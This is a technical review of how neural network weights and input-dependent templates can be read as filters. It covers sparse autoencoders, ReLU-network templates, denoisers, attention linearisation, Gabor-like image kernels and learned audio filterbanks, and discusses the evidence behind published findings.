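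The difference of averages also depends on which images are compared. Fel and colleagues estimated it from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. If they had compared water birds on water with land birds on land, the direction would have reflected the type of bird as well as the background.

A sparse autoencoder has both a filter and a pattern for each feature. It is a small network that represents a layer's outputs as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its encoder computes how active each feature is by taking the inner product of the layer's outputs with a weight vector, which acts as the filter, then adding a bias and usually applying a ReLU. Its decoder rebuilds the layer's outputs as a sum of one vector per feature, weighted by these activities, and this vector acts as the pattern.

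Suppose two features have the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. An encoder that reads the first feature without interference from the second needs the weights (1, −0.75), because their inner product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero. The negative weight is there only to cancel the other feature. With more features than dimensions, no encoder can cancel all the others.

Fel and colleagues cite evidence from trained autoencoders that a feature's encoder weights shift away from the directions of other features that often occur with it, while its decoder weights do not. They recommend using the encoder weights to detect a feature and the decoder vector to specify or change it. The decoder vector is also the better one to plot or compare with other features, because a large entry in the encoder weights may be due to a different feature.

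## Deep networks as inner products whose templates change with the input

A first-layer unit has one weight per pixel or sample, so we can plot its weights as an image or waveform, though the plot may not show what the unit responds to. A unit in a later layer also computes an inner product, ⟨w, φ⟩, but φ lists the previous layer's outputs. Each entry of w therefore corresponds to a unit in the previous layer, and training determines what those units compute and their order.

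### Hidden weights depend on the layer below

Let A be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors and satisfies AᵀA = I. Applying A to both the weights and their inputs changes nothing:

⟨Aw, Aφ⟩ = ⟨w, AᵀAφ⟩ = ⟨w, φ⟩.

The weights w = (2, 0) and inputs φ = (3, 1) have inner product 6. Multiplying both by the matrix A with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 gives weights (1.41, 1.41) and inputs (2.83, 1.41), whose inner product is still 6. In a plot of the original weights, the unit would appear to use only its first input, while in a plot of the transformed weights it would appear to use both equally. If the layer below is linear, the two networks compute the same function, so hidden weights can't be interpreted without knowing what their inputs are.

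A ReLU between the layers removes most of this freedom, because rotating before the ReLU isn't the same as rotating after it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the only invertible matrices one can move through a ReLU are permutations combined with positive rescalings. In a small convolutional network that classifies photographs, they also transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network lost significantly less accuracy after a random permutation and rescaling than after a random rotation.

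The remaining freedom still makes a raw plot of the weights useless. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains, reordering the units of a hidden layer does not change the network's function, and neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. The size of a single hidden weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. In a convolutional layer, only the channels can be reordered, so positions within a kernel keep their meaning.

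Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, deal with this by pairing each hidden weight with a picture of what its input unit responds to. One car unit in InceptionV1 responds broadly to window features above wheel features. They also multiply the weight matrices of successive layers, ignoring the nonlinearities, to express a unit in terms of a much earlier layer.

The multiplied weights can be close to zero even when the influence is strong. InceptionV1, for example, contains boundary detectors that respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture on a given side excites such a unit by one route and inhibits it by another, so the two routes nearly cancel in the multiplied weights. They cancel exactly in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Its multiplied weights are 1 − 1 = 0, but the output depends on x everywhere.

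### One template for each input

The cancellation disappears if the product takes account of which ReLUs are on. For a given input, each ReLU multiplies its number by 1 or 0. Collect these factors in a diagonal matrix D. A network with one hidden layer, with weights W, biases b and output weights v, then computes

y = ⟨v, D(Wx + b)⟩ = ⟨WᵀDv, x⟩ + ⟨Dv, b⟩.

The right-hand side is a single inner product with the input itself, plus a bias. The vector WᵀDv is the template for this input. It has the input's original coordinates, pixels or samples, so reordering or rescaling the hidden units doesn't affect it. With more layers, the product has more factors.

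The function f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂) has two hidden units and no biases, and it has four templates:

| Input | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂) | Template | Inner product = f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | (1, −2) | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| (3, −1) | 4 | 0 | (1, −1) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 3 | (0, −1) | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| (−3, −1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

At (3, 1) both units are on, so the template is (1, −1) − (0, 1) = (1, −2). At (3, −1) the second unit is off, so the template is (1, −1). Each template applies to a whole region of the plane. A layer of n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ such regions.

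*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) gives the general account. It shows that networks built from convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs, pooling and skip connections are affine splines, which are functions made of flat pieces, each with its own slope and offset. (Max pooling fits because, for a given network input, it selects one value in each pooling window and multiplies the others by zero.) The output is A[x]x + B[x], where the matrix A[x] and the bias vector B[x] depend on the region that contains x. Each row of A[x] is the template for one class, and the class scores are the outputs of a bank of matched filters that depends on the input image.

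Since the template is constant within a region, it equals the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which backpropagation computes in one pass. Subtracting ⟨template, x⟩ from the output gives the bias. Researchers had already plotted such gradients as saliency maps, and Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that the maps are exact for these networks but only approximate for networks with a smooth nonlinearity such as the sigmoid.

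Their plotted templates for photographs and digits look rather incoherent, although the inner products are high for the correct class. Their theory gives a reason not to expect the airplane template to look like a typical airplane. They derive the best templates for an idealised network that can choose any template for each training image, subject to a limit on total size. The template for the correct class is a positive multiple of the image, and the templates for the other classes are negative multiples of it. With ten classes, the correct template is nine times as long as each of the others. Such a network has memorised its training set, and its templates reproduce the input without showing what images of the class have in common. In trained digit classifiers, the correct and incorrect templates were closer to opposite in direction in larger networks.

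### The bias carries part of the output

The bias also changes with the input. Adding a bias of 1 to the second unit of the example gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ + 1). At (3, 1) the template is still (1, −2), with inner product 1, but the second unit now contributes a bias of −1, so the output is 0. At (3, −2) that unit is off and contributes no bias.

Balestriero and Baraniuk measured how much this matters by classifying CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without the bias term. A network trained without biases classified 76.0% of the test images correctly by template matching alone. One trained with biases got 78.5%, which fell to 66.5% when they dropped the bias at test time. A network trained with biases and batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers inside the network, got 80.6% with the bias and 34.6% without it. So templates suffice when the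 network is trained without biases, but the most accurate network lost more than half of its accuracy when the bias was removed.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that a saliency map with one number per input cannot both stay constant within each linear region of the network and always be enough, together with the input, to recover the output. A linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, but the map has only D numbers. Their example is 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the template is 0, so the entire output comes from the bias. They propose reporting the contribution of every bias in the network alongside the template, and they observe that the biases hidden in batch normalisation are often much larger than the explicit ones.

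### Denoisers as adaptive filters

A network that removes noise from images has one output per pixel, and so one template per pixel. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) reports that the total bias of such networks stays small at the noise levels used in training but grows sharply beyond them, where performance collapses. Removing every additive constant makes the output exactly a matrix times the noisy image, and the resulting networks performed well even at noise levels far outside the training range.

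Each row of that matrix is a filter for one output pixel. Its weights sum to one, so it computes a local average, although some weights are negative. In photographs, the filters averaged over uniform regions without crossing edges, and they widened as the noise increased. Mohan and colleagues saw this in four architectures.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, look at the whole matrix instead of its rows. It is approximately symmetric, so one can write the denoiser's output as

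f(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ,

where the eₖ form an orthonormal basis and both eₖ and the gains λₖ depend on the noisy image y. A convolution with a symmetric kernel has the same form, with sinusoids as the fixed eₖ and the frequency response as the λₖ. The network's atoms turned out to be oscillating patterns too, but they followed the contours of the image and filled its uniform regions.

The architecture and training method, as well as the data, evidently bias networks towards these atoms. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images for which such oscillating patterns are not the best basis, and the networks still kept some of them. The choice of training images matters less, since denoisers trained on two separate sets, each of about 100,000 faces, computed nearly the same function.

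### The neural echo

*The Neural Echo* (Wang, Gaa and colleagues, August 2026) describes the same matrix in the language of classical image filtering. For a given image x, the output is Tx + d, where T is the matrix for that image and d is the bias. Row i of T, called a drain echo, is a local filter kernel containing the weights with which the input pixels contribute to output pixel i. Column j, the source echo, contains the effect of input pixel j on every output pixel. It acts as an impulse response, but it differs from pixel to pixel, whereas the impulse response of an ordinary convolution is the same at every position. The paper plots d separately as the bias echo.

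The full matrix is usually too large to store. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels it has about 4.3 billion entries. The algorithm computes single columns instead:

1. Pass the image through the network and record which ReLUs are on.
2. Pass an impulse through the same layers with all additive terms set to zero, multiplying by the recorded on/off states instead of applying the ReLUs afresh.

Applying the transposed layers in reverse order gives the rows. Passing the first layer's bias through the later layers, including their additive terms, gives the bias echo.

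The impulse must be run with the recorded ReLU states. In the example at (3, 1), the impulse (0, 1) gives (−1, 1) in the hidden layer. Both units are recorded as on, so both numbers pass, and the result is −1 − 1 = −2, the second entry of the template. The real network outputs −1 for (0, 1), because its first ReLU switches off. A source echo is therefore the impulse response of the linear map that the network applies to this image, and the network itself would respond differently to an isolated bright pixel.

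Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method on DnCNN, a convolutional network that predicts the noise in an image and subtracts it. They trained it on black-and-white images with noise of standard deviation 15, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and tested it on a simple shape of 32 × 32 pixels. They compared it with a bilateral filter, a classical method that averages pixels, giving less weight to those that are farther away or differ more in brightness. They tuned the filter's two standard deviations for the lowest error, which gave 12.5 pixels for distance and 43 levels for brightness. At this brightness setting, the filter reduces a pixel's weight to 89% for a difference of 21 levels, which is typical between two noisy copies of the same shade, and to about two parts in a hundred million for a pixel of the opposite colour.

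The network's echo resembled the bilateral filter's, giving weight to nearby pixels of similar brightness. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use both nearness and similar brightness. The mean squared error was 2.08 for the network and 15.46 for the filter.

The evidence that the network resembles the bilateral filter is thin. The comparison shows an echo at only one location in one two-shade image. On such an image, any good denoiser would average within a shape and not across its border, which always looks like a preference for similar brightness. The filters that Mohan and colleagues found in photographs are better evidence because they followed the edges of much more varied images. The resemblance also doesn't explain why the network's error is seven times smaller than the bilateral filter's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network adapts more strongly to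 brightness, which could point to a better weight function for the classical filter.

### How far a template reaches

A template is exact throughout the region around its input, but that region may be small. In the example, moving from (3, 0.01) to (3, −0.01) changes the template from (1, −2) to (1, −1), while the output barely changes. Mohan and colleagues warn that small changes to an image alter the on/off states and therefore the matrix. A plotted template is thus a poor guide to the effect of large edits to the image.

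The template also doesn't show how the input determines it, and a full explanation of the output would have to cover this as well as the inner product. At (−3, −1), for example, the template is (0, 0). This correctly describes the effect of small changes to the input, but it doesn't explain why the output is zero. The output is zero because the two inputs together keep both units off.

A linear network's template is its weight vector, so the difference between filter and pattern directions applies to templates too. A bright spot in a template may only cancel noise, so it need not mark a part of the image that contains evidence for the class.

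It is easy to find a decomposition that reproduces the output. For any function f and any nonzero input x, the vector f(x)x/‖x‖² has the inner product f(x) with x. At (3, 1) in the example, this vector is (0.3, 0.1), and its inner product with the input is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, which is the correct output. This template gives no information about the function beyond its value at that point. The ReLU template is more informative because it also gives the correct output for every other input in the region and the correct response to small changes.

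### Attention

Attention is the central operation of the transformer networks behind current language models. For each position in a text or image, an attention layer outputs a weighted average Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a linear function of the input at position i and the weights αᵢ also depend on the input. Wang and colleagues include transformers in their framework because attention acts as a weighting matrix that the input determines. This is correct if the αᵢ are frozen at their current values, and the resulting matrix reproduces the output exactly. Unlike in a ReLU network, however, this matrix does not generally equal the gradient, so it may not describe how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026) uses the product rule to show that the gradient also contains a term for the change in the attention weights, which need not be zero.

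A simplified attention layer with two numbers as input shows how large the disagreement can be. Let the weights be x₁/(x₁ + x₂) and x₂/(x₁ + x₂), so that the output is (x₁² + x₂²)/(x₁ + x₂). At (3, 1) the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is 2.5. Two templates reproduce it:

- the frozen weights (0.75, 0.25), since 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5;
- the gradient (0.875, −0.125), since 2.625 − 0.125 = 2.5.

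The frozen template and the gradient give opposite signs for the effect of x₂. Raising x₂ to 1.1 lowers the output to 2.49, as the gradient predicts, because the larger x₂ shifts weight away from x₁. The frozen template correctly describes how the layer mixed the two numbers at the original input, but it wrongly predicts that raising x₂ would raise the output.

The gradient reproduces the output in this example only because doubling both inputs doubles the output. Real attention lacks this property because it computes its weights with exponentials. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) restores it with a wrapper that subtracts the image's mean, divides by its standard deviation, runs any network, and then reverses both steps. The gradient times the image then equals the output exactly, even for a transformer, and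 each pixel's filter sums to one. Saied and Fleuret compared the filters of SwinIR, a transformer for restoring images, with and without the wrapper. Both versions were trained only on noise of standard deviation 25, and the test image had noise of standard deviation 5. The plain network's filters were diffuse, while the wrapped network's filters followed the edges.

Without a wrapper, getting an exact matrix requires freezing. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates of several language models with up to 70 billion parameters. For a given prompt, the resulting matrices reproduced the model's final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary gradient did not reproduce it. Golden notes that the matrices hold only at the prompt they were computed for and are extremely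 different for nearby inputs.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix. The main input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions to likely next words such as "most". These matches are limited evidence of what the model computes, because the uninformative construction f(x)x/‖x‖², extended to an output vector, also gives a matrix whose only input and output directions are the input and output themselves. Words that appear in neither the input nor the output are better evidence. For example, in some models the output directions included terms for the geography around the Golden Gate Bridge.

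## Filters found in networks trained on images and sound

Convolutional kernels, unlike most hidden weights, are useful to plot in every layer because positions within a kernel still correspond to relative positions in the image or sound. Researchers have plotted many kernels and taken their Fourier transforms. They find the same few shapes in very different networks but disagree about why.

### From simple cells to AlexNet

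Neuroscientists knew these shapes long before they appeared in trained networks. They describe the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, the edge-sensitive cells that Hubel and Wiesel found, as localised, oriented and band-pass. Each cell responds to a small part of the scene, to edges or bars at one angle, and to one range of spatial frequencies. A two-dimensional Gabor filter, a striped pattern multiplied by a Gaussian, has all three properties.

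*Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) describes how Olshausen and Field obtained such shapes from photographs in 1996. They looked for a set of atoms such that a weighted sum of only a few could rebuild any small patch of a photograph. Under this requirement, called sparsity, the best atoms resembled Gabor filters. Many were shifted copies of one another, because the method treated every patch separately. A convolutional version, which uses the same atoms at every position, finds a more varied set. These atoms are pattern directions, not filter directions, because they rebuild the image.

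In 2012, similar kernels appeared in the first layer of AlexNet, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's image classifier, although its training did not require sparsity. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fits a Gabor function to each first-layer kernel of a trained network. A first layer usually mixes oriented kernels with round blobs, but when the network had an extra filtering layer in front, the next layer contained only sharply oriented kernels. The analysis then kept only the 48 kernels that correlated best with their fits, so it describes the most Gabor-like kernels rather than typical ones.

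### How alike first layers are

Researchers usually judge by eye whether a filter is "Gabor-like". In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) replaced this judgement with a measurement. They took the principal components of the training patches, which are the eigenvectors of the patches' covariance, and computed the root mean square of each component's inner products with all the kernels. The resulting list of values is the energy profile. For photographs, each component is concentrated in a narrow band of frequencies, so the energy profile is in effect the frequency response of the whole layer.

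VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights had nearly identical profiles, with a correlation of 0.99. Changing the width of the first layer left the correlation at 0.98. The profiles of VGG11 and ResNet18, which have rather different architectures, had a correlation of 0.87. The trained profile had almost no correlation with the profile of the starting weights. All the trained layers were most sensitive to intermediate spatial frequencies.

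Two experiments suggest that intermediate frequencies are not especially useful for recognising objects, even though very low frequencies mostly reflect lighting and very high ones are noisy. Chowers and Weiss trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and the profiles still correlated with the ordinary ones at 0.90 to 0.96. When they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest, the accuracy of deep networks barely changed, because the later layers compensated.

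Their own explanation is that gradient descent learns the strong components of the data first. For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derive that after t training steps of size η the layer's sensitivity to component i is proportional to

(1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the root-mean-square size of that component in the patches. Take three components with λ = 10, 1 and 0.1, standing for low, intermediate and high frequencies, and η = 0.005. After one step the sensitivities are 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, so the layer mainly follows the data. After 100 steps they are about 0.10, 0.39 and 0.05, with the peak in the middle. If training went on for ever they would reach 0.1, 1 and 10. The layer would then whiten its input, meaning that every component would leave it with the same strength.

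The derivation assumes that the labels are uncorrelated with the individual components, and the correlations measured in CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet were close to zero. The formula also fitted the profiles of ordinary nonlinear networks very well. As it predicts, trained layers partly whiten their input. Pixels ten places apart in a photograph have a correlation above 0.5. Random kernels leave it almost unchanged, while trained kernels reduce it to about 0.2.

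The shape of the first-layer filters may matter more in a shallow network, which has fewer later layers to compensate for a poor first one. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, put fixed Gabor filters in front of several classifiers. They trained each classifier on photographs of ten objects taken from one distance and tested it on photographs taken from the other distances. AlexNet's average accuracy rose from 61.9% to between 66.0% and 68.6%, depending on the filter set. ResNet18, which is much deeper, scored 92.1% without the filters and between 88.2% and 94.4% with them.

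### The same spatial patterns in every later layer

In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) studied layers beyond the first. They trained VGG-11, which has eight convolutional layers, on ImageNet, with kernels enlarged to 7 × 7 to make them easier to see. Each layer has one spatial kernel for each pair of input and output channels. They treated each kernel as a list of 49 numbers, computed the 49 × 49 covariance matrix over all the pairs, and took its eigenvectors. The leading eigenvectors are the spatial patterns that account for most of the kernels' weights.

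Every layer after the first had the same few leading patterns, slightly wider in deeper layers. The first layer had different patterns. The later layers differed mainly in their eigenvalues, that is, in how much they used each pattern. The same patterns also appeared with 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 kernels, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Training on random labels produced slightly distorted versions of them.

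Guth and Ménard then built a network that could not learn spatial filters. In each layer, ten frozen kernels filter every channel separately, and a learned 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position. The ten kernels are the five leading eigenvectors and their negatives, so the ReLU between the two steps discards no information about the five coefficients. They report that this network recovers most of the ordinary network's performance, but they give no accuracy figure.

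So a network can do nearly all of its learning in the channel weights. It may not need these particular spatial patterns. Guth and Ménard cite work by Cazenavette and colleagues in which spatial kernels frozen at random values led to similar performance. The channel weights, however, depend on the task. Two networks trained on different random labels had similar channel weights in the first five layers, but the similarity between true-label and random-label networks was only about 0.2, on a scale where randomly rotated weights would score 0. The difference between a network that recognises objects and one that has memorised random labels is therefore mostly in the channel weights, which can't be plotted as pictures.

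Some of the agreement between spatial patterns follows from symmetry alone. Suppose the statistics of three-weight kernels stay the same under left–right reversal, as one would expect for photographs. Then the covariance between the first and second weights equals that between the second and third. Multiplying the covariance matrix by (1, 0, −1) therefore gives zero in the middle and opposite numbers at the ends, so (1, 0, −1) is an eigenvector whatever the network has learned. Symmetry fixes much less in a 7 × 7 kernel, so agreement there is better evidence.

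Small kernels also have poor frequency resolution. For a wave running along a row, a 3 × 3 kernel acts as three weights, one per column. The squared gain of these weights is a quadratic function of cos ω, where ω is the frequency, so it has at most one peak or trough between the constant signal and the fastest alternation. Every 3 × 3 kernel therefore favours low frequencies, high frequencies or a middle band, or suppresses a middle band. This is true even of kernels with random weights, so calling a 3 × 3 kernel a band-pass filter is usually correct but uninformative.

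Networks of the ConvNeXt family already separate the two steps, with one 7 × 7 kernel per channel followed by 1 × 1 mixing. For 96 channels this takes 13,920 weights, whereas an ordinary 7 × 7 convolution takes 451,584. Babaiee and colleagues grouped millions of these kernels by shape and found by a search that eight were enough to replace them without a major loss of accuracy. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, show that all eight are close to simple operations on a Gaussian blur:

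- the blur itself;
- a sharpening filter;
- a horizontal and a vertical difference;
- four very fine differences, centred about half a pixel off the middle.

They replaced the eight kernels with the idealised versions in a ConvNeXt network and trained it on ImageNet. It was almost as accurate as a network that learned its kernels from scratch. The idealised versions that worked best were those whose Gaussian widths reproduced the learned kernels' spread, rather than those with the smallest entry-by-entry difference from the learned kernels. So the resemblance between two kernels in a plot is an imperfect guide to whether one can replace the other.

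### Why filters become localised

A sinusoid across the whole patch would also respond to a single frequency and orientation, so band-pass tuning does not explain why trained kernels often occupy only part of their input. The analysis by Chowers and Weiss cannot explain this localisation either, because mixing the kernels with an orthogonal matrix leaves the energy profile unchanged but can spread out localised kernels. Sparse coding produces localised atoms, and so does independent component analysis, which finds directions whose coefficients are as independent as possible. Both methods build an efficiency requirement into the objective, but a classifier has no such requirement.

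Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, attribute localisation to the training dynamics. They study a single ReLU unit, with inputs arranged in a circle, trained to distinguish two classes of signal that differ only in the distance over which inputs are correlated. Early in training, under simplifying assumptions about the data, the update to weight i has two terms. One mainly limits the size of the weights. The other is φ(ρᵢ), where ρᵢ is the correlation between input i and the unit's inner product in the class with longer-range correlations. The function φ depends on the distribution of a single input's values.

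If the inputs are Gaussian, φ(ρ) works out to 0.80ρ, a straight line. The statistics are the same at every position, so each sinusoid in the weights then grows or shrinks independently of the others, and nothing favours one place on the circle. If the inputs only take the values 1 and −1, φ curves upwards:

| Correlation ρ | φ, Gaussian inputs | φ, inputs of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
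| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Inputs that already correlate strongly with the unit now get disproportionately large weight updates. Their weights grow, the correlation rises further, and the weights become concentrated in one place. Simulations with many units agreed with this. They also agreed with the prediction that on elliptical distributions, whose probability density is constant on ellipsoids, the units' weights stay spread out even when extreme values are common. Earlier work had treated frequent extreme values as a sign that localisation would follow. However, the evidence comes from artificial signals and small networks, and the equation describes only the beginning of training.

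A third account derives the shapes from symmetry. *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields* (Lindeberg, 2026) requires the first stage of a visual system to be linear and to treat all positions alike. Going from a finer to a coarser scale must always take the same form and never create new structure, such as a brighter peak. Together with some technical conditions, these requirements imply smoothing with Gaussian kernels, and the receptive fields are then derivatives of Gaussians. Because the image of a surface stretches when the viewer moves, the family must also include stretched and rotated versions, so that responses to two views of the same object can be matched. Lindeberg reports that the predicted variety agrees with measurements in animals, including the range of elongations in mice.

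This theory describes what a visual system ought to contain. It does not model training or refer to the data, so it predicts the same filter shapes whatever the images are like. For trained networks, the simulations by Lufkin and colleagues contradict this prediction, since Gaussian inputs produced no localised filters. Symmetry could still explain why Gaussian derivatives work so well as replacements for learned kernels.

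The filters' shapes are not enough to decide between the theories. A Gabor filter with a sine wave and the first derivative of a Gaussian both have a bright lobe beside a dark one. If the two Gaussians are equally wide and the wave advances by one radian per standard deviation, the two filters have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the difference between them is almost invisible on a 7 × 7 grid of weights.

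### Kernels learned from raw sound

Kernels for sound often have hundreds of weights, so they can resolve many more frequencies than image kernels. The 2016 paper *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* hypothesised that a convolutional layer acts like a wavelet transform. It tested this on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short recordings in ten classes, such as sirens, drilling and dog barks. The researchers downsampled the recordings to 8,000 samples per second, trained a network on them, and Fourier-transformed the first-layer kernels.

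Most kernels were band-pass filters with centre frequencies below 2,500 Hz. Sorted in order, these frequencies rose almost exponentially, as wavelet scales usually do, and the paper takes this as support for its hypothesis. But the mel scale is also nearly exponential over much of its range, which weakens the evidence. The bandwidths of a wavelet family must also grow in proportion to the centre frequencies, and the paper does not check this. Kernels of 72 samples at this sampling rate have a frequency resolution of about 111 Hz, so the lowest-frequency kernels could not have bandwidths narrow enough to stay in proportion.

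The network with learned kernels was less accurate than one given standard features. With 32 kernels of 72 samples, or 9 milliseconds, it classified 65.97% of the recordings correctly. Lengthening the kernels to 160 samples reduced this to 62.12%, and doubling their number to 64 gave 63.53%. A network that received mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the mel spectrum, reached 69.03%. That network reached 78.34% on sound with 22,500 samples per second, but that run also used more coefficients and took a majority vote over one-second clips.

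The paper wrongly gives the Morlet and Mexican-hat wavelets as examples of orthonormal bases. The Fourier transform of the Mexican hat is never negative, so the inner product of two copies of different widths at the same position is a sum of nonnegative numbers and cannot be zero. If one copy is twice as wide as the other, their cosine similarity is 0.57. Copies of the Morlet wavelet overlap for a similar reason.

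The other error is the formula for recovering the sound from the first layer's output. It multiplies each output by the inverse of the kernel's weights, but the only inverse a list of weights has is the list of its reciprocals, and these do not generally recover the signal. For example, the kernels (2, 1) and (1, 2) applied to the signal (1, 3) give the coefficients 5 and 7. The reciprocals give 5 × (½, 1) + 7 × (1, ½) = (9.5, 8.5), which is not a multiple of (1, 3). The dual atoms (2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2)/3 give exactly (1, 3). The published reconstruction of a dog's bark, which the researchers also smoothed and realigned, has roughly the same outline as the original. This is weak evidence for the formula, since the outputs are large when the bark is loud and small when it is quiet, so almost any set of vectors multiplied by them would follow that outline.

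In speech recognition, unrestricted kernels can do better than mel features. *Multi-Span Acoustic Modelling using Raw Waveform Signals* (von Platen, Zhang and Woodland, 2019) compared kernels of different lengths on noisy speech, where a network with mel features got 18.1% of the words wrong. Kernels of 400 samples, the usual length, had an error of 20.2%. Kernels of 50 samples, about 3 milliseconds, had an error of 19.3%, or 18.3% with a larger stride. Using three sets of 50-sample kernels, with different strides so that each set covered a different length of sound, reduced the error to 17.1%. On recordings of meetings, this design had an error of 29.3%, against 31.1% for mel features.

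Like wavelets, some kernels in that network had finer time resolution because their weights were near zero outside a small part of their length. The kernels' centre frequencies did not follow the mel scale, although earlier studies of raw-waveform networks had found filters much like mel filters. The best design's advantage therefore did not come from rediscovering the standard features. Part of it may come from the longer stretch of sound the network used, up to 190 milliseconds, compared with 125 for the mel features.

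### Kernels restricted to a family

Some layers, like the one that Chen and colleagues designed for machine faults, train only the parameters of a formula for each kernel. SincNet, which Ravanelli and Bengio introduced in 2018, uses band-pass filters with two parameters, the lower and upper cut-off frequencies f₁ and f₂. In cycles per sample, the kernel is

h[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), with sinc(x) = sin(x)/x.

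Each term passes all frequencies below its cut-off, so the difference passes the band between the two cut-offs. Before training, the cut-offs are set on the mel scale (*Learning neural audio features without supervision*, 2022). After training, the bands can be read directly in hertz, as in *SincDPNet* (2026), a network with a few thousand parameters that recognises bathroom activities from sound.

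*LEAF* (2021) uses complex Gabor filters instead, each with a centre frequency and a bandwidth. The layer squares the magnitude of each filter's output, which removes the phase, and smooths the result over time with a Gaussian. A final step with trainable parameters compresses the loud parts and normalises each channel by its recent level. The paper's main result is that one set of a few hundred parameters, trained on eight datasets at once, outperformed fixed mel filters.

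Comb filters suit sounds with harmonics, such as voices and musical notes. The layer in Churchwell, Kim and Smaragdis (2025), *Combolutional Neural Networks*, adds a delayed copy of its own output to the signal,

y[n] = x[n] + 0.9 y[n − K].

Expanding the recursion shows that this, too, is an inner product, whose atom has the values 1, 0.9, 0.81, … at samples spaced K apart, going back in time. If a sinusoid's period is K samples, or K divided by a whole number, the samples it contributes add in phase and the gain is 10. Halfway between two such frequencies, the gain is 0.53. Training adjusts only each filter's fundamental frequency.

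### How far training moves the filters

Such kernels nearly always start from a sensible arrangement, so filters that are mel-like after training may simply not have moved. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, measured this movement. They trained 40 LEAF filters from four starting arrangements on two tasks, detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 species of bird. Two of the arrangements, mel and bark, follow human hearing, the third has equal steps in hertz, and the fourth is random.

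The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between each filter's frequency response before and after training, which is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that do not overlap. The speech column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network scores a random stretch of speech above a random stretch without speech. In the "fixed" runs, the filters could not change, but the compression step could.

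| Start | Distance moved, speech | Distance moved, birds | Speech AUC, fixed → learned | Bird accuracy, fixed → learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.839 → 0.858 | 71.6% → 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.778 → 0.840 | 71.4% → 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.816 → 0.846 | 70.8% → 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.765 → 0.759 | 68.1% → 71.5% |
| Ordinary log-mel spectrogram | – | – | 0.881 | 69.7% |

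The filters moved little when trained on speech and more when trained on bird sounds. Each bank kept its overall arrangement, except the randomly initialised bank trained on bird sounds, which drifted towards equal steps. The distances overstate some of the movement, because a small shift of a narrow filter counts as a large distance.

For speech, the learned bank that started from random positions was about 0.1 worse in AUC than the one that started from equal steps, so training did not always find the best arrangement of filters for the task. A learned bank that looks like the mel scale is therefore not evidence that the task favours the mel scale. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the optimisation method is the cause. Later layers may also make up for most differences between filter banks, in which case training would move the filters little.

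Other filters do change during training, as the fundamental frequencies of the comb filters did in a small transcription experiment by Churchwell and colleagues. Several converged on the same value, and two settled near 243.5 Hz, half the frequency of the highest note in the set, so their second harmonics nearly matched that note. In *Learning spectro-temporal representations of complex sounds with parameterized neural networks*, Riad, Karadayi and colleagues (2021) trained two-dimensional Gabor filters, which respond to patterns over time and frequency, on top of a mel spectrogram. The filters differed between tasks, and those for human voices were closer to one another than to those for birds. The filters trained on speech also had parameters similar to those measured in the human auditory cortex.

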